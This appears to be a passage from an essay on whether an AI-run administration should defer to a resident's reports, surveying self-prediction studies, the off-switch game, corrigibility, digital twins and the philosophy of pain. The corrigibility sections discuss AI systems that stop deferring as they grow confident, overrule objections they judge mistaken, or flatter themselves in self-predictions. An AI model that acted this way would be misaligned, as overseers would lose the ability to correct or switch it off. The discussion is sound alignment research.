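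The study closest to the administration's problem is *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026). Blandfort and Pawar asked language models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as dropping a correct answer when a user objects, then compared the predictions with the models' behaviour across nine sets of tests. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.04, which is almost no relation. When a model could also see its own past record, the correlation rose to 0.19, but an outside model with the same record reached 0.28. When models saw the exact test questions, the correlation was 0.24 if they answered for themselves and 0.28 if they answered for AI agents in general. The only dependable effect of asking a model about itself was to make the predictions more flattering.

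These results are about machines and don't show that people lack privileged access, but the same controls apply to tests of people. To run the test on the resident, an experimenter would need an outsider with all of her evidence, though much of it is in her memory. Morris and his colleagues came fairly close with their study of homes and films, but their observers were other people, who may have used the evidence less well than a good model would. The outsider should also be as similar to the resident as possible, perhaps a twin or someone of her age on the same shift. The resident should answer once for herself and once for people like her in general, because if the general answer predicts her equally well, she is only applying a theory about workers. Blandfort and Pawar add that we learn little from the test where everyone behaves alike. If the schedule hurt everyone's back, a resident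 with no self-knowledge could still correctly say that it would hurt hers.

The experimenter would also need to learn the truth from a source other than the two competitors. That is easy if the question is whether she will comply within three months, but very hard if it is whether her back hurts.

Her report could still be useful if it lost this contest, just as the witness in the first example improved the predictor's estimate despite being less accurate. To measure what reports add, the administration would do better to forecast outcomes for many residents with and without their reports, then compare the accuracy of the two sets of forecasts on new cases.

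### What it is worth to let her decide

The administration must also choose whether to impose the schedule, drop it, or let the resident decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same choice for a robot that is designed to serve a person but is uncertain about what would be good for her. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

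Let U be the value of the action to her, with doing nothing counted as 0. Without waiting, the robot can get the average value of acting, E[U], or 0 if that is better. A rational person who knows U will allow the action when it is good for her and stop it when it is bad, so waiting yields the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. The gain from waiting is

E[max(U,0)] − max(E[U],0)

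The gain from letting the person decide can't be negative, because she only removes the bad outcomes. It is zero if the robot is already certain whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues compare this to a standard result about the value of information, treating her decision as the information.

Leaving aside her colleagues for now, suppose the administration thinks the schedule is probably good for the resident. Its estimate of U follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so there is a 16 per cent chance that the schedule is bad for her. On average, imposing the schedule is worth 1 and letting her decide is worth 1.083, a gain of 0.083.

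That assumes she never makes a mistake. If she instead blocks a good schedule or accepts a bad one in some fraction of cases, unrelated to how much is at stake, each mistake loses the full value of the right choice. When the average of U is positive, waiting becomes worse than imposing the schedule once her error rate exceeds the expected harm from imposing it divided by the average absolute value of U. Here that threshold is 0.083 divided by 1.167, or about 7 per cent.

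| Standard deviation of the forecast (mean 1) | Chance the schedule is bad for her | Gain from letting her decide, if she never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | 0.4% |

Halving the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 cuts the error rate that the administration can tolerate by a factor of about 17. An objector who is wrong one time in a hundred would be well worth obeying in the second row but not in the third.

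The figures depend on the shape of the forecast as well as its spread. If the forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the schedule is rarely bad for her and hardly ever very bad. If the schedule instead has a 95 per cent chance of being worth 2 to her and a 5 per cent chance of being worth −18, perhaps because it could cripple her, the mean is still 1. But letting her decide now gives a better result on average as long as she errs in fewer than about 32 per cent of cases. So an administration can be 95 per cent sure that the schedule is good for her and still do better by deferring to her, even if she is often wrong, provided she can recognise the disaster.

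The kind of mistake she makes also matters. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues model a person who errs mainly when little is at stake, which seems more realistic than random errors. If the resident judges U with some normally distributed error, most of her mistakes will be about schedules that are nearly neutral for her. If U has a mean and standard deviation of 1, letting her decide is then worthwhile until she is wrong about 16 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent if her errors are random.

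Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues accept that sometimes nobody should have the switch. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows it should drive there safely, and the toddler could hardly judge whether something had gone wrong. They attribute this to the toddler's limited reasoning, and add that it clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. But their mathematics doesn't distinguish the two cases. Every adult has some tendency to err, and if the robot is completely certain about U, any such tendency makes waiting the worse choice.

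### Listening to an objection without obeying it

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) shows that even a small chance of error can make it better not to ask. In its example, an AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, and the assistant treats all values as equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and letting her decide is worth 40.5 if her answer is accurate. But Alice might lie or deceive herself, or the assistant might mishear her. If the chance of such an error is more than about 1.2 per cent, the assistant does better to book without asking.

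Neth also separates learning what someone wants from deferring to it, which the original game treats as nearly the same. An assistant that only listens keeps all its options, and an ideal reasoner with free information never expects to lose by listening. Deferring means giving up the option to book after a refusal. With a 2 per cent chance of a misleading answer, the assistant would book whatever Alice said, so listening is worth the same as booking at once and deferring is worth slightly less.

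The same holds for the resident when the only options are to impose the schedule or drop it. Below the 7 per cent limit, her objection makes the schedule look bad on balance, so an administration that listens will drop it. Above the limit, her objection still lowers the estimate, but not below zero, and the schedule goes ahead. Her report can therefore carry information, measured in bits, without improving the decision. With more options, the report can become useful, because an objection too weak to justify dropping the schedule may well justify sending someone to look at her chair.

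Power over the outcome may also make her reports less informative. In the first example, 20 per cent of uninjured people reported an injury. If that figure rose to 50 per cent because people learned that such reports get schedules cancelled, a report would raise the probability of injury from 0.10 to only about 0.13. Neth lists such strategic signals among the reasons an AI might not defer. The administration could reduce the problem by asking people how their backs are and, separately, whether they want their schedules changed.

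Neth's more general worry is about the AI's initial beliefs about what people want. The off-switch game appealed to people partly because it seemed to remove the need to specify human preferences correctly in advance. But once people's answers can mislead, whether the AI defers depends on those initial beliefs, which may be just as hard to get right as a specification of preferences. An AI with strange initial beliefs could treat an accurate objection as the person's mistake.

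### When the predictor is too sure of itself

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) gives a reason to expect such trouble. In the study, a robot whose model of human preferences left out something people cared about obeyed less often than it should have. A robot whose model included irrelevant factors obeyed more often, and still did better for the person than one that obeyed every order. The study therefore recommends erring towards the more complex model.

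A predictor trained on attendance, sleep and output might have no variable for what a day of worship means to the resident. Its forecast that the schedule suits her would then be too confident. Suppose the forecast's standard deviation should be 1 but the predictor uses 0.5, and that she is wrong 3 per cent of the time. With the correct standard deviation, letting her decide is worth about 1.05, against 1 for imposing the schedule. With the predictor's, letting her decide is worth only about 0.97, so the administration overrules her. Nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake, because the formula also gives a low tolerance for her errors when the smaller standard deviation is correct.

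The study suggests a partial check. A robot that estimates preferences from orders in one standard way should nearly always obey the first order it receives. If it would disobey that order, its model is probably missing something and it should become more obedient. An administration could apply the same idea when its predictor's forecast would lead it to dismiss a first objection, by treating the conflict as a sign of a possible fault in the predictor. But the study also concludes that a robot with a perfect model can always do better than one that simply obeys, so it does not recommend obedience for its own sake.

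The original game also assumes that the person knows what the action would do for her. In a partially observable version, each side may know things that the other does not, and even an AI helping a perfectly rational person will sometimes do best by acting without giving that person the chance to switch it off. Suppose the administration knows that a new chair is arriving on Monday and will make the schedule suit the resident well. She doesn't know this and reasonably objects. If the administration can tell her about the chair, it should do so and let her decide. More communication never lowers the best result that the two can reach together, but a limited channel can make the AI defer less often. This could happen, for example, if a short message from her gives the AI the information it needed, so it has less reason to let her decide.

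### Deference that learning uses up

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* brings these difficulties together in describing an obstacle to making an AI *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct it or switch it off. (This sense is unrelated to incorrigible self-reports.) The scheme it criticizes makes the AI uncertain about its own goals, so that people can tell it to accept being switched off on the grounds that they know something about those goals that it doesn't. But the AI may do better to learn what people know by observing them and then carry on without them.

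*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents this as a dispute between CHAI and MIRI. CHAI is the Berkeley group of Stuart Russell, one of the four researchers behind the off-switch game. MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, thinks CHAI's approach will fail.

The table above shows that as the AI learns, the spread of its estimate narrows, which reduces both the gain from waiting and the rate of human error it can tolerate. If the administration learns from the resident's objections what she wants, each objection makes the next one less likely to be worth obeying.

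One reply is that this is harmless if the AI has learned correctly. An administration that knew for certain that the schedule was bad for the resident would drop it before she complained, and one that knew it was good for her would be overruling a mistaken objection. This seems right about her welfare but is much less reassuring about safety, because an AI that has become certain of something false will also treat objections as mistakes. The 2022 essay illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure about the colour, so it has a reason to ask, but it has no doubt about the paperclips. The administration might likewise ask the resident which of two new schedules she prefers and never consider that she might want neither.

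Learning what someone wants is also different from learning how she is. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues point out that a robot could know a person's preferences exactly and still make a disastrous choice because it lacks a fact that she has. The resident's wish to be free of pain may be the easiest thing to learn about her, and the administration could be certain of it for life. But it would have to find out each morning whether her back hurts. Her reports of pain could therefore keep adding information long after her preferences were known, unless the predictor had another way to detect the pain.

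An AI that defers to people only because it is uncertain what they want may stop deferring as it becomes more certain. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes instead giving an AI separate objectives in a strict order of priority. Deference comes first, then keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth and limiting side effects, with the assigned task last. No amount of success at the task can make up for a failure to defer, however confident the AI is about what people want. Nayebi proves that this works in a single round of the partially observable game, and extends the guarantee to AIs that act over many steps and learn the objectives imperfectly.

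The drawback is that such an AI also defers when the person is wrong and its own judgment is better, as with the toddler in the car. An administration built this way would have to decide in advance whose objections count and on what subjects. Within those limits, the resident could stop the schedule even if the predictor had forecast her complaint word for word.

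## Comparing models' predictions of people with people's own

The examples so far assume that the predictor forecasts the resident's behavior better than she does. To check this, the administration would need an outcome that both can forecast and neither can define, such as whether she is working the new hours in three months. It would collect both forecasts on the same day and later compare them with the attendance records. Either could do better once by luck, so it would repeat the test with many residents. It would also test a crude rule such as "everyone complies", which might be more accurate than both.

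Psychologists have compared people's predictions about themselves with predictions by their friends, roommates and parents. Most tests of AI models don't ask people to predict anything. Researchers survey people and have the model guess their answers. Many researchers then compare the model's accuracy with how closely people match their own answers when they retake the survey a few weeks later.

### Dividing by a person's own consistency

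Suppose the administration asks the resident 100 yes-or-no questions on 1 March and repeats them on 15 March. She gives the same answer to 80 of them. The predictor, which has seen neither set of answers, matches 72 of her answers from 1 March. Dividing 72 by 80 gives 0.90, so the predictor reproduces her answers 90 per cent as well as she does. The division keeps the score from penalising the predictor for her own inconsistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that a score of 1.0 on this scale means that the model matches the person's own consistency.

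The ratio can make a model look better than it is, because guessing by coin flip would match about 50 of her answers and score 0.63. Her own consistency is 30 points above chance, and the predictor achieves 22 of those points, or 73 per cent.

A score above 1.0 is also possible, but it doesn't show that the model predicts her answers better than she could. Suppose she has a usual answer to each question and gives it 89 per cent of the time, slipping at random otherwise. Her two sets of answers will agree about 80 per cent of the time, because 0.89² + 0.11² = 0.80. A model that always gave her usual answer would match 89 per cent of her answers and score 1.11. Her own answers on 15 March weren't meant as a forecast, and she might also score 1.11 if somebody asked her what she usually says.

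### Friends, roommates and parents

People tend to forecast their own behaviour too favourably. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), the psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked Cornell students about an upcoming charity daffodil sale. Eighty-three per cent expected to buy at least one flower, and on average they thought 56 per cent of their fellow students would. In the end, 43 per cent did. In another of their studies, students expected to give away $2.44 of a $5 payment and thought their peers would give $1.83. Students who faced the real choice gave $1.53.

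Dunning and Emily Balcetis later found the same pattern for other good deeds. In The Psychologist, they describe asking one group to forecast what they and their peers would do, then putting an equivalent group in the real situation. Using separate groups matters because making a forecast can change what someone does. In a 1980 experiment by Steven Sherman, 48 per cent of people asked to predict whether they would collect for a cancer charity said yes, but only 4 per cent of others agreed when asked without warning. When the people who had made predictions later got the real request, 31 per cent agreed. Asking the resident whether she will hold out may likewise strengthen her resolve, so the administration would also need to follow some residents whom nobody had asked.

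According to The Psychologist, Balcetis and Dunning found that people understand how a situation will influence their peers but don't apply that understanding to themselves. Someone predicting whether she will behave well may therefore do better to ask what most people would do.

All these figures are averages, which can hide something that each person knows. *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction* (Epley and Dunning, 2006) distinguishes bias, meaning how far forecasts are too high or too low overall, from discrimination, meaning how well forecasts separate the people who will do something from those who won't. Self-predictions were more biased than predictions about other people, but they tended to discriminate better. For example, the people who were surest that they would vote were more likely to vote than those who had doubts, even though the group as a whole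 was too confident.

This matters to the administration because bias is much easier to correct. Suppose residents who say they are 90 per cent sure of holding out actually hold out 50 per cent of the time, and those who say 60 per cent hold out 20 per cent of the time. The administration could subtract 40 points from every forecast and get a useful estimate. A predictor that gave every resident a 35 per cent chance might be right on average, but its forecasts wouldn't distinguish the two groups.

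In a 1999 study, Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross found a similar mixture among students who had recently started dating someone. They asked the students, their roommates and their parents to predict whether the relationship would last. The students were more optimistic and more confident than the observers, and their forecasts tended to be less accurate. But what the students said about the quality of the relationship was a good guide to whether it would last, and they gave it too little weight in their predictions. An outsider could have predicted better than the students or the observers by asking the students how the relationship was going and ignoring how long they thought it would last.

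The psychologist Simine Vazire proposes in *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010) that people know the internal side of their personality, including how anxious or optimistic they are, better than others do. In her model, those who know them well are better judges of their overt behaviour, such as how funny or assertive they are. She adds that someone who feels extraordinarily proud of who they are has high self-esteem, whatever their friends think. People therefore know some of their own traits better partly because their feelings define those traits.

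Vazire's 2010 experiment used a stricter standard, comparing ratings with behaviour in laboratory tests. She had 165 people rate themselves, and had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and related traits, while friends were the best judges of intelligence and creativity, where vanity is more likely to distort self-ratings. On traits such as talkativeness, all three kinds of rater were about equally accurate. If the pattern extends to the resident, she is the better judge of how bad the schedule makes her feel, but an observer has a better chance of predicting whether she will go along with it.

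### Facebook likes and two-hour interviews

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, 2015) is the best-known early comparison of human and machine judgments of personality. It used a model trained to predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire from the pages they had "liked" on Facebook. The model's predictions correlated with people's self-ratings at 0.56, against 0.49 for ratings by a Facebook friend. The model needed about 10 likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to match or beat a spouse.

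One headline Razinsky collects, from the same year, reads "When Facebook knows you better than you know yourself". The comparison with friends and spouses couldn't show that, because people's own ratings served as the correct answers. But Youyou and her colleagues also compared how well the model's personality scores and people's self-ratings predicted 13 other facts about them. The model's scores did better on four: Facebook activity, the size of the person's social network, field of study and substance use. A model built from Facebook data has an obvious advantage on the first two.

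Language models made it possible to predict people's answers to almost any question, not just those on a fixed personality test. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, the model chose the person's own answer 68.85 per cent of the time. When asked again two weeks later, people repeated their own answers 81.25 per cent of the time. Measured relative to that repeat rate, the model's normalized accuracy was 0.85. A model given only the person's age, gender, race and politics scored 0.71 on the same measure.

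The interview therefore added about 14 points. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls this the best evidence available on how closely a model can copy a particular person, but notes that it measures only whether recorded answers agree. Nobody who knew the participants judged the copies, and nobody followed them over a longer period.

In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to the interviewer's. Given both the interview and the person's other survey answers, the model reached 72.8 per cent, against 79.5 per cent for the people themselves, a ratio of 0.92. People's consistency over the two-week gap was mostly higher than the survey's own estimates from panels questioned again after two years. A longer gap would probably lower the people's own score, which is the denominator of that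 ratio.

The model did much worse when people had money at stake. Participants played five economic games in which they decided, for example, how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model given their interview and survey answers was off by 0.29 on average. A guess of the group's average for every person was off by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The two-hour interviews gave the model no measurable help in predicting how much people would share. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is involved.

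They propose adding records of observed behaviour, and cite earlier work in which a model with a log of someone's everyday computer use predicted their later behaviour accurately. The administration's predictor would presumably have such records, so its forecasts of what the resident will do could be much better than these.

Its forecasts of her answers might still depend on what she has said. For about one survey question in ten, the interview already stated the answer, and for about four in ten it gave the model something to infer the answer from. The model learned about these people because they had talked about themselves. (Park and two of his colleagues have since founded a company that develops such simulations, though the study was designed before that.)

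### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

A *digital twin*, in this research, is a language model given a large record of one person's answers and asked to answer new questions as that person would. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built twins of 2,058 Americans who had each answered about 500 questions. They tested the twins on 17 held-back tasks, most of them classic experiments on biases in judgment. The twins scored 71.72 per cent, against 81.72 per cent when people repeated the tasks, a ratio of about 0.88.

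The scoring gives partial credit for near misses on numerical scales, and random guessing earned 59.17 per cent, or a ratio of 0.72. The twins' score was only a little over halfway between random guessing and people's own consistency.

Twins that are accurate on average can also greatly underestimate how many people will refuse something. One task described a flu that kills 10 per cent of those who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5 per cent of those who take it. About 45 per cent of people refused the vaccine, but only 4 per cent of their twins did. An administration that tested this policy on the twins would have expected almost no one to object.

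In a harder test of the twins, the same research group invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including their attitudes to hiring algorithms and their willingness to share a news article (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*).

| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
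| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (language model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here measures how close each answer is to the person's, and the correlation measures how well the model tells one person from another. Once the model had the demographic facts, adding hundreds of answers about personality, thinking and money did not significantly change its accuracy. The added answers did improve the correlation, but only to about 0.2. Peng and colleagues explain how one measure can improve without the other. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that answers 3 for both is off by one point each time. A model that answers 3 and 5 is off by the same amount, but it correctly shows which person feels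 less in control. Epley and Dunning distinguished the same two kinds of accuracy in people's forecasts of themselves.

The correlations that Park's team reported were much higher partly because they measure something different. Park's team tested whether the model's answers rose and fell with each person's answers across questions. A model can do well on that test by predicting what most people think about each topic. Peng's team tested whether the model could predict which people would score high on a given question. The resident needs the second kind of test, since she is objecting to a schedule that may suit most of her colleagues.

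The twins did somewhat better at predicting groups. Their average answer to a question differed from the real average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng's team compares to the error from surveying ten people. But the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, which suggests that many unusual views are missing from them.

Some of the twins' errors would favour an AI government. They gave more accepting answers about hiring by algorithm than the people they imitated, and rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive. Their answers also seemed more socially desirable, much as people's do when they forecast their own generosity. If an administration used twins like these to estimate how many residents minded being managed by a machine, the estimate would probably be too low. The twins were also more accurate for people with moderate religious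 habits than for those at the extremes, so the resident who will not give up her day of worship may belong to a group they imitate badly.

Peng's team tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation from any version was 0.232. Park and colleagues' results in the 2026 revision were more encouraging. Their simulations gave the same answer as the real person on 73 per cent of questions and the same answer as a simulation given no information about the person on 64 per cent, so they no longer mostly reproduced the model's default answers. Accuracy also became more even across education and income groups, but the accuracy gap between people with different religious habits grew.

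The newer model may explain part of the improvement. The questions probably matter too, because Park's team predicted answers to one part of a survey from the rest of it, whereas many of Peng's studies used situations unlike anything in the twins' records. A complaint about a new policy is more like the situations in Peng's studies.

### Predicting choices with Centaur

Centaur comes closer to predicting what people do. Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced it in *Nature* in 2025 as a general model of human thinking. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on people's step-by-step choices in psychology experiments. *Synthetic Personalities* reports that the training data covered more than 60,000 participants, 10 million choices and 160 experiments. Binz and his colleagues reported that Centaur was better than existing psychological models at predicting the choices of people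 outside its training data.

In these tests, Centaur is usually given someone's earlier choices in an experiment and predicts the next one. If a person has picked the left-hand slot machine nine times after a win, for example, Centaur can use that to predict the tenth choice. It can therefore adapt to an individual, but only from that person's recent choices in the same task. So far, its skill at predicting the next choice hasn't carried over to predicting a particular person's views. Digital twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1. The researchers suggest that the reason may be the older Llama model underlying Centaur or the unfamiliar format of their questions.

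Binz and his colleagues compared Centaur with other models, not with participants' forecasts of their own choices. A participant choosing between two machines may know that she is about to try the other one, so she could predict her choice better than any model that had only her past choices. Her forecast could also be worse than the model's if she is less patient than she thinks.

### Patients who cannot be asked

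Medicine has the most practical reason to predict what people want, because some patients can no longer say. Doctors usually ask a relative what such a patient would have chosen. The study *I Wish I Knew* asked 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over about their partner's wishes for end-of-life care and checked the answers with the partner. Depending on the question, between 35 and 81 per cent were right, although more than 80 per cent felt they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well.

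*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The models were right up to 70.6 per cent of the time, and were more accurate than partners even when they had only demographic data. That figure should be compared with the accuracy of making the same prediction for everyone. If two-thirds of the sample wanted resuscitation, always predicting "yes" would be right 67 per cent of the time.

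The comparison also needs a figure for how often people change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that about 30 per cent of patients change their treatment preferences in ways nobody could have predicted. If that rate holds for decisions about resuscitation, a model with 70 per cent accuracy may be close to the best achievable for a decision some years away. For a decision next week, much higher accuracy could be possible.

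Language models might also draw on what the patient has written or said. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a proposal to train a model on each patient's own texts and records, though they have not yet completed and tested a detailed prototype. Separately, the National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and an early version of its system. That figure would be weaker evidence of accurate prediction if the participants saw the system's suggestion before agreeing with it, since people in the choice-blindness experiments defended answers they had never given.

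A model that predicts a group's choices well may still predict individuals' choices poorly. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 predicted 70.5 per cent of the treatment choices of 50 artificial patients generated from real cancer patients' answers. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* points out that such results come from patients with similar preferences and leave open whether the model could tell apart patients who want different things.

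Earp and his colleagues acknowledge that any such predictor is hard to check. An unconscious patient can't confirm the forecast, and a patient who recovers may have changed in the meantime, so even their later verdict isn't conclusive. They argue that the best available method is to describe hypothetical illnesses to people who can still decide, ask what they would want, and see whether the model predicts their answers. The predictor is therefore judged against what people say for themselves, even though doctors would use it only when the patient can't speak. It is an alternative to having relatives speak for the patient, and that role gives doctors no grounds for using it to overrule a patient who is awake and objecting.

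### When the person's answer is the correct answer

The studies differ in what they predict and in how they decide who was right.

| Study | What it predicts | Groups or individuals | What counts as correct | Did people forecast themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epley and Dunning | Acts, such as giving to charity | Both | What people did | Yes |
| MacDonald and Ross | Whether a couple stays together | Individuals | Whether they did | Yes |
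| Youyou and colleagues | Personality ratings | Individuals | People's own ratings | No |
| Park and colleagues | Survey answers and choices in games | Mainly individuals | People's own answers and choices | No |
| Toubia and colleagues | Answers to survey experiments | Both | People's own answers | No |
| Peng and colleagues | Mostly answers to new studies | Both | Mostly people's own answers | No |
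| Centaur | Choices in experiments | Individuals | What people chose | No |
| *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* | Wish for resuscitation | Individuals | People's own stated wish | No |

No model in the table was tested against people's forecasts of themselves. The human studies compared those forecasts only with predictions by friends and parents and with general expectations about other people. The administration may well have a predictor that is more accurate than people's own forecasts, but it can't cite these scores as proof.

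When a test counts the person's own answer as correct, a model's prediction can't show that the person was wrong. Suppose the resident would rate her life 5 out of 10 if she were candid, but writes 7 because she doesn't want trouble with the administration. A model that predicts 7 gets full marks. A model that predicts 5, her candid rating, loses marks, and if the administration kept adjusting that model to improve its score, it would end up predicting 7 too. The same would happen if she had misjudged her own feelings. A high score on such a test shows that a model is good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes.

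Better models won't remove this limit. Even if a model predicted every answer the resident would ever give, that would not be evidence that it captured her state more accurately than her answers do. Such evidence would require predictions that differ from her answers and prove correct by some other standard. That standard is hard to find for her back pain, because researchers usually use people's reports of how much they hurt to develop even the brain scans meant to detect pain.

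## Weighing a report of pain

If a brain scan contradicted the resident's report about whether her back hurt, the administration would have to explain how the scan could be right. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke gave a well-known reason to think it couldn't be, by comparing pain with heat. Heat is the motion of molecules, which is different from the feeling of heat. A room can be hot with nobody in it to feel warm, and people can feel hot in a cold room. Kripke thought that pain, by contrast, is the feeling itself, so a person is in pain whenever she feels pain and only then, whatever her nerves are doing.

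Someone who feels hot in a cold room can learn from a thermometer that the room is cold. If Kripke is right, no instrument can show in the same way that the resident is wrong about being in pain. If an instrument read zero while her back felt sore, the reading would only show that the instrument doesn't detect soreness.

The resident could be wrong about part of her complaint, because "my back hurts" has two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2019), in its entry on pain, notes that people describe pains as if they were physical things in the body, yet often think of them as private and beyond correction. Langland-Hassan, in *Pain and Incorrigibility*, separates damage in a body part from the sensation it usually causes. A man who hits his thumb with a hammer has a pain in his thumb, but if he puts it in a bucket of ice, nobody says that there is a pain in the bucket. An amputee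 can have the sensation of a hurting foot with no foot to damage. If the resident means that something is wrong with her lower back, a doctor might show that she is mistaken, since an injury in one place can hurt in another, but that would not show that she feels no pain.

Defenders of her authority often add an account of how she knows about the sensation. Bertrand Russell called it *acquaintance*, an awareness that doesn't depend on being aware of anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with knowing that it rained last night because the pavement is wet. That inference can be wrong, since somebody may have hosed the pavement down. The resident doesn't infer her pain from such a sign, and on this theory no process comes between the pain and her awareness of it.

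William James raised a difficulty for such theories in 1884. A person can be in contact with a sensation without knowing what kind of sensation it is. The resident has to judge whether hers is pain, stiffness or tiredness, and she might get it wrong. Brie Gertler and David Chalmers have suggested that someone can pick out a sensation just by attending to it and thinking "I'm now experiencing this quality". It is hard to see how that thought could be false, but it doesn't help the administration, which can't tell what "this quality" is until she calls it pain. To give the administration something it can act on, she has to classify the sensation, and she could make a mistake in doing so.

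### What Mary could tell the administration

Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) introduced Mary, a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. If so, her complete physical knowledge left something out. Similarly, a physiologist born unable to feel pain, as a few people are, could know everything about the resident's nerves and predict every wince, yet not know what the ache is like. The predictor may not know this either.

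Philosophers disagree about what Mary gains. David Lewis argued that she acquires an ability to imagine and recognise red, not a new fact, and Jackson later gave up his original conclusion. Even if Mary does learn a fact, and the resident knows a fact of this kind about her back, the resident can't pass it on in words, just as Mary couldn't learn it from the descriptions in her books. The administration can learn from "My back hurts" that the resident is in pain, but not what the pain is like, so Jackson's argument gives no reason to expect her report to add information.

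The missing knowledge also might not change what the administration does. If the administration knows that she has the ache, that it wakes her twice a night, and that she would accept a longer journey to work to be rid of it, it can choose the schedule she would prefer. Similarly, a doctor who has never had a kidney stone can prescribe the right painkiller.

The knowledge might matter more when the administration weighs her pain against somebody else's convenience. How much she would give up to end the pain is an imperfect guide to how bad it is, because a resident with little money can't offer much. A ruler that had never suffered might consistently give pain too little weight. It could reduce that risk by asking people who had experienced both the pain and the inconvenience, but it would then depend on their reports.

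Jackson's argument has another consequence that helps her. If physical facts alone don't reveal which states hurt, the administration must have learned which ones do from people who said when they were hurting. Those reports, like the old entries in her pain diary, would have helped calibrate the predictor, even if her report today adds nothing.

### Believing that it hurts

Kripke's comparison concerns the feeling of pain, while a sincere report expresses a belief about that feeling. Langland-Hassan shows how easily the two are confused. The usual argument that such beliefs are infallible, meaning they can't be false (he calls this "incorrigible"), is that if you believe you are in pain, it appears to you that you are, and if it appears to you that you are in pain, you are. Therefore, if you believe you are in pain, you are.

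The argument uses "appears" ambiguously. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them and believes they are equal, so they appear unequal to her in one sense and equal in another. If "appears" refers to belief, the argument's first step is trivial and its second asserts the conclusion. If it refers to how things feel, the first step asserts that anyone who believes she is in pain feels pain, which is what the argument had to prove. So the fact that pain is a feeling doesn't show that people can't have false beliefs about it.

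David Armstrong described introspection as a scanning process in the brain that takes mental states as input and produces beliefs about them. On this account, a pain causes the belief that one is in pain. Since a cause and its usual effect can in principle occur separately, Armstrong thought a person could be in pain without believing it, or believe it without being in pain. He also accepted that one person's scanner could be connected to another person's mind and give direct awareness of what that other person felt. An administration that built such a connection would know about the resident's pain in the same way she does.

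Sydney Shoemaker objected that if Armstrong were right, a perfectly rational person could be "self-blind". She would have ordinary sensations and the concept of pain, but could recognise her own pains only by watching what she did. He thought this was impossible. Amy Kind answered that even if every rational person is aware of her own mind, an inner scanner might be what makes her aware of it.

Langland-Hassan adds the case of delusions. Some people with schizophrenia believe that another person's thoughts have entered their minds. If people can be so wrong about that, it isn't obvious why they couldn't also be wrong about pain. Defenders of infallibility can reply, as they do about Churchland's spy, that believing you are in pain causes the pain. Langland-Hassan accepts that this may sometimes happen but doubts that it always does, as infallibility requires. Another reply is that the concept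 of pain contains a faint pain, so nobody could apply it without hurting. But then "I am not in pain" would always be false, and most people can read about pain without feeling any.

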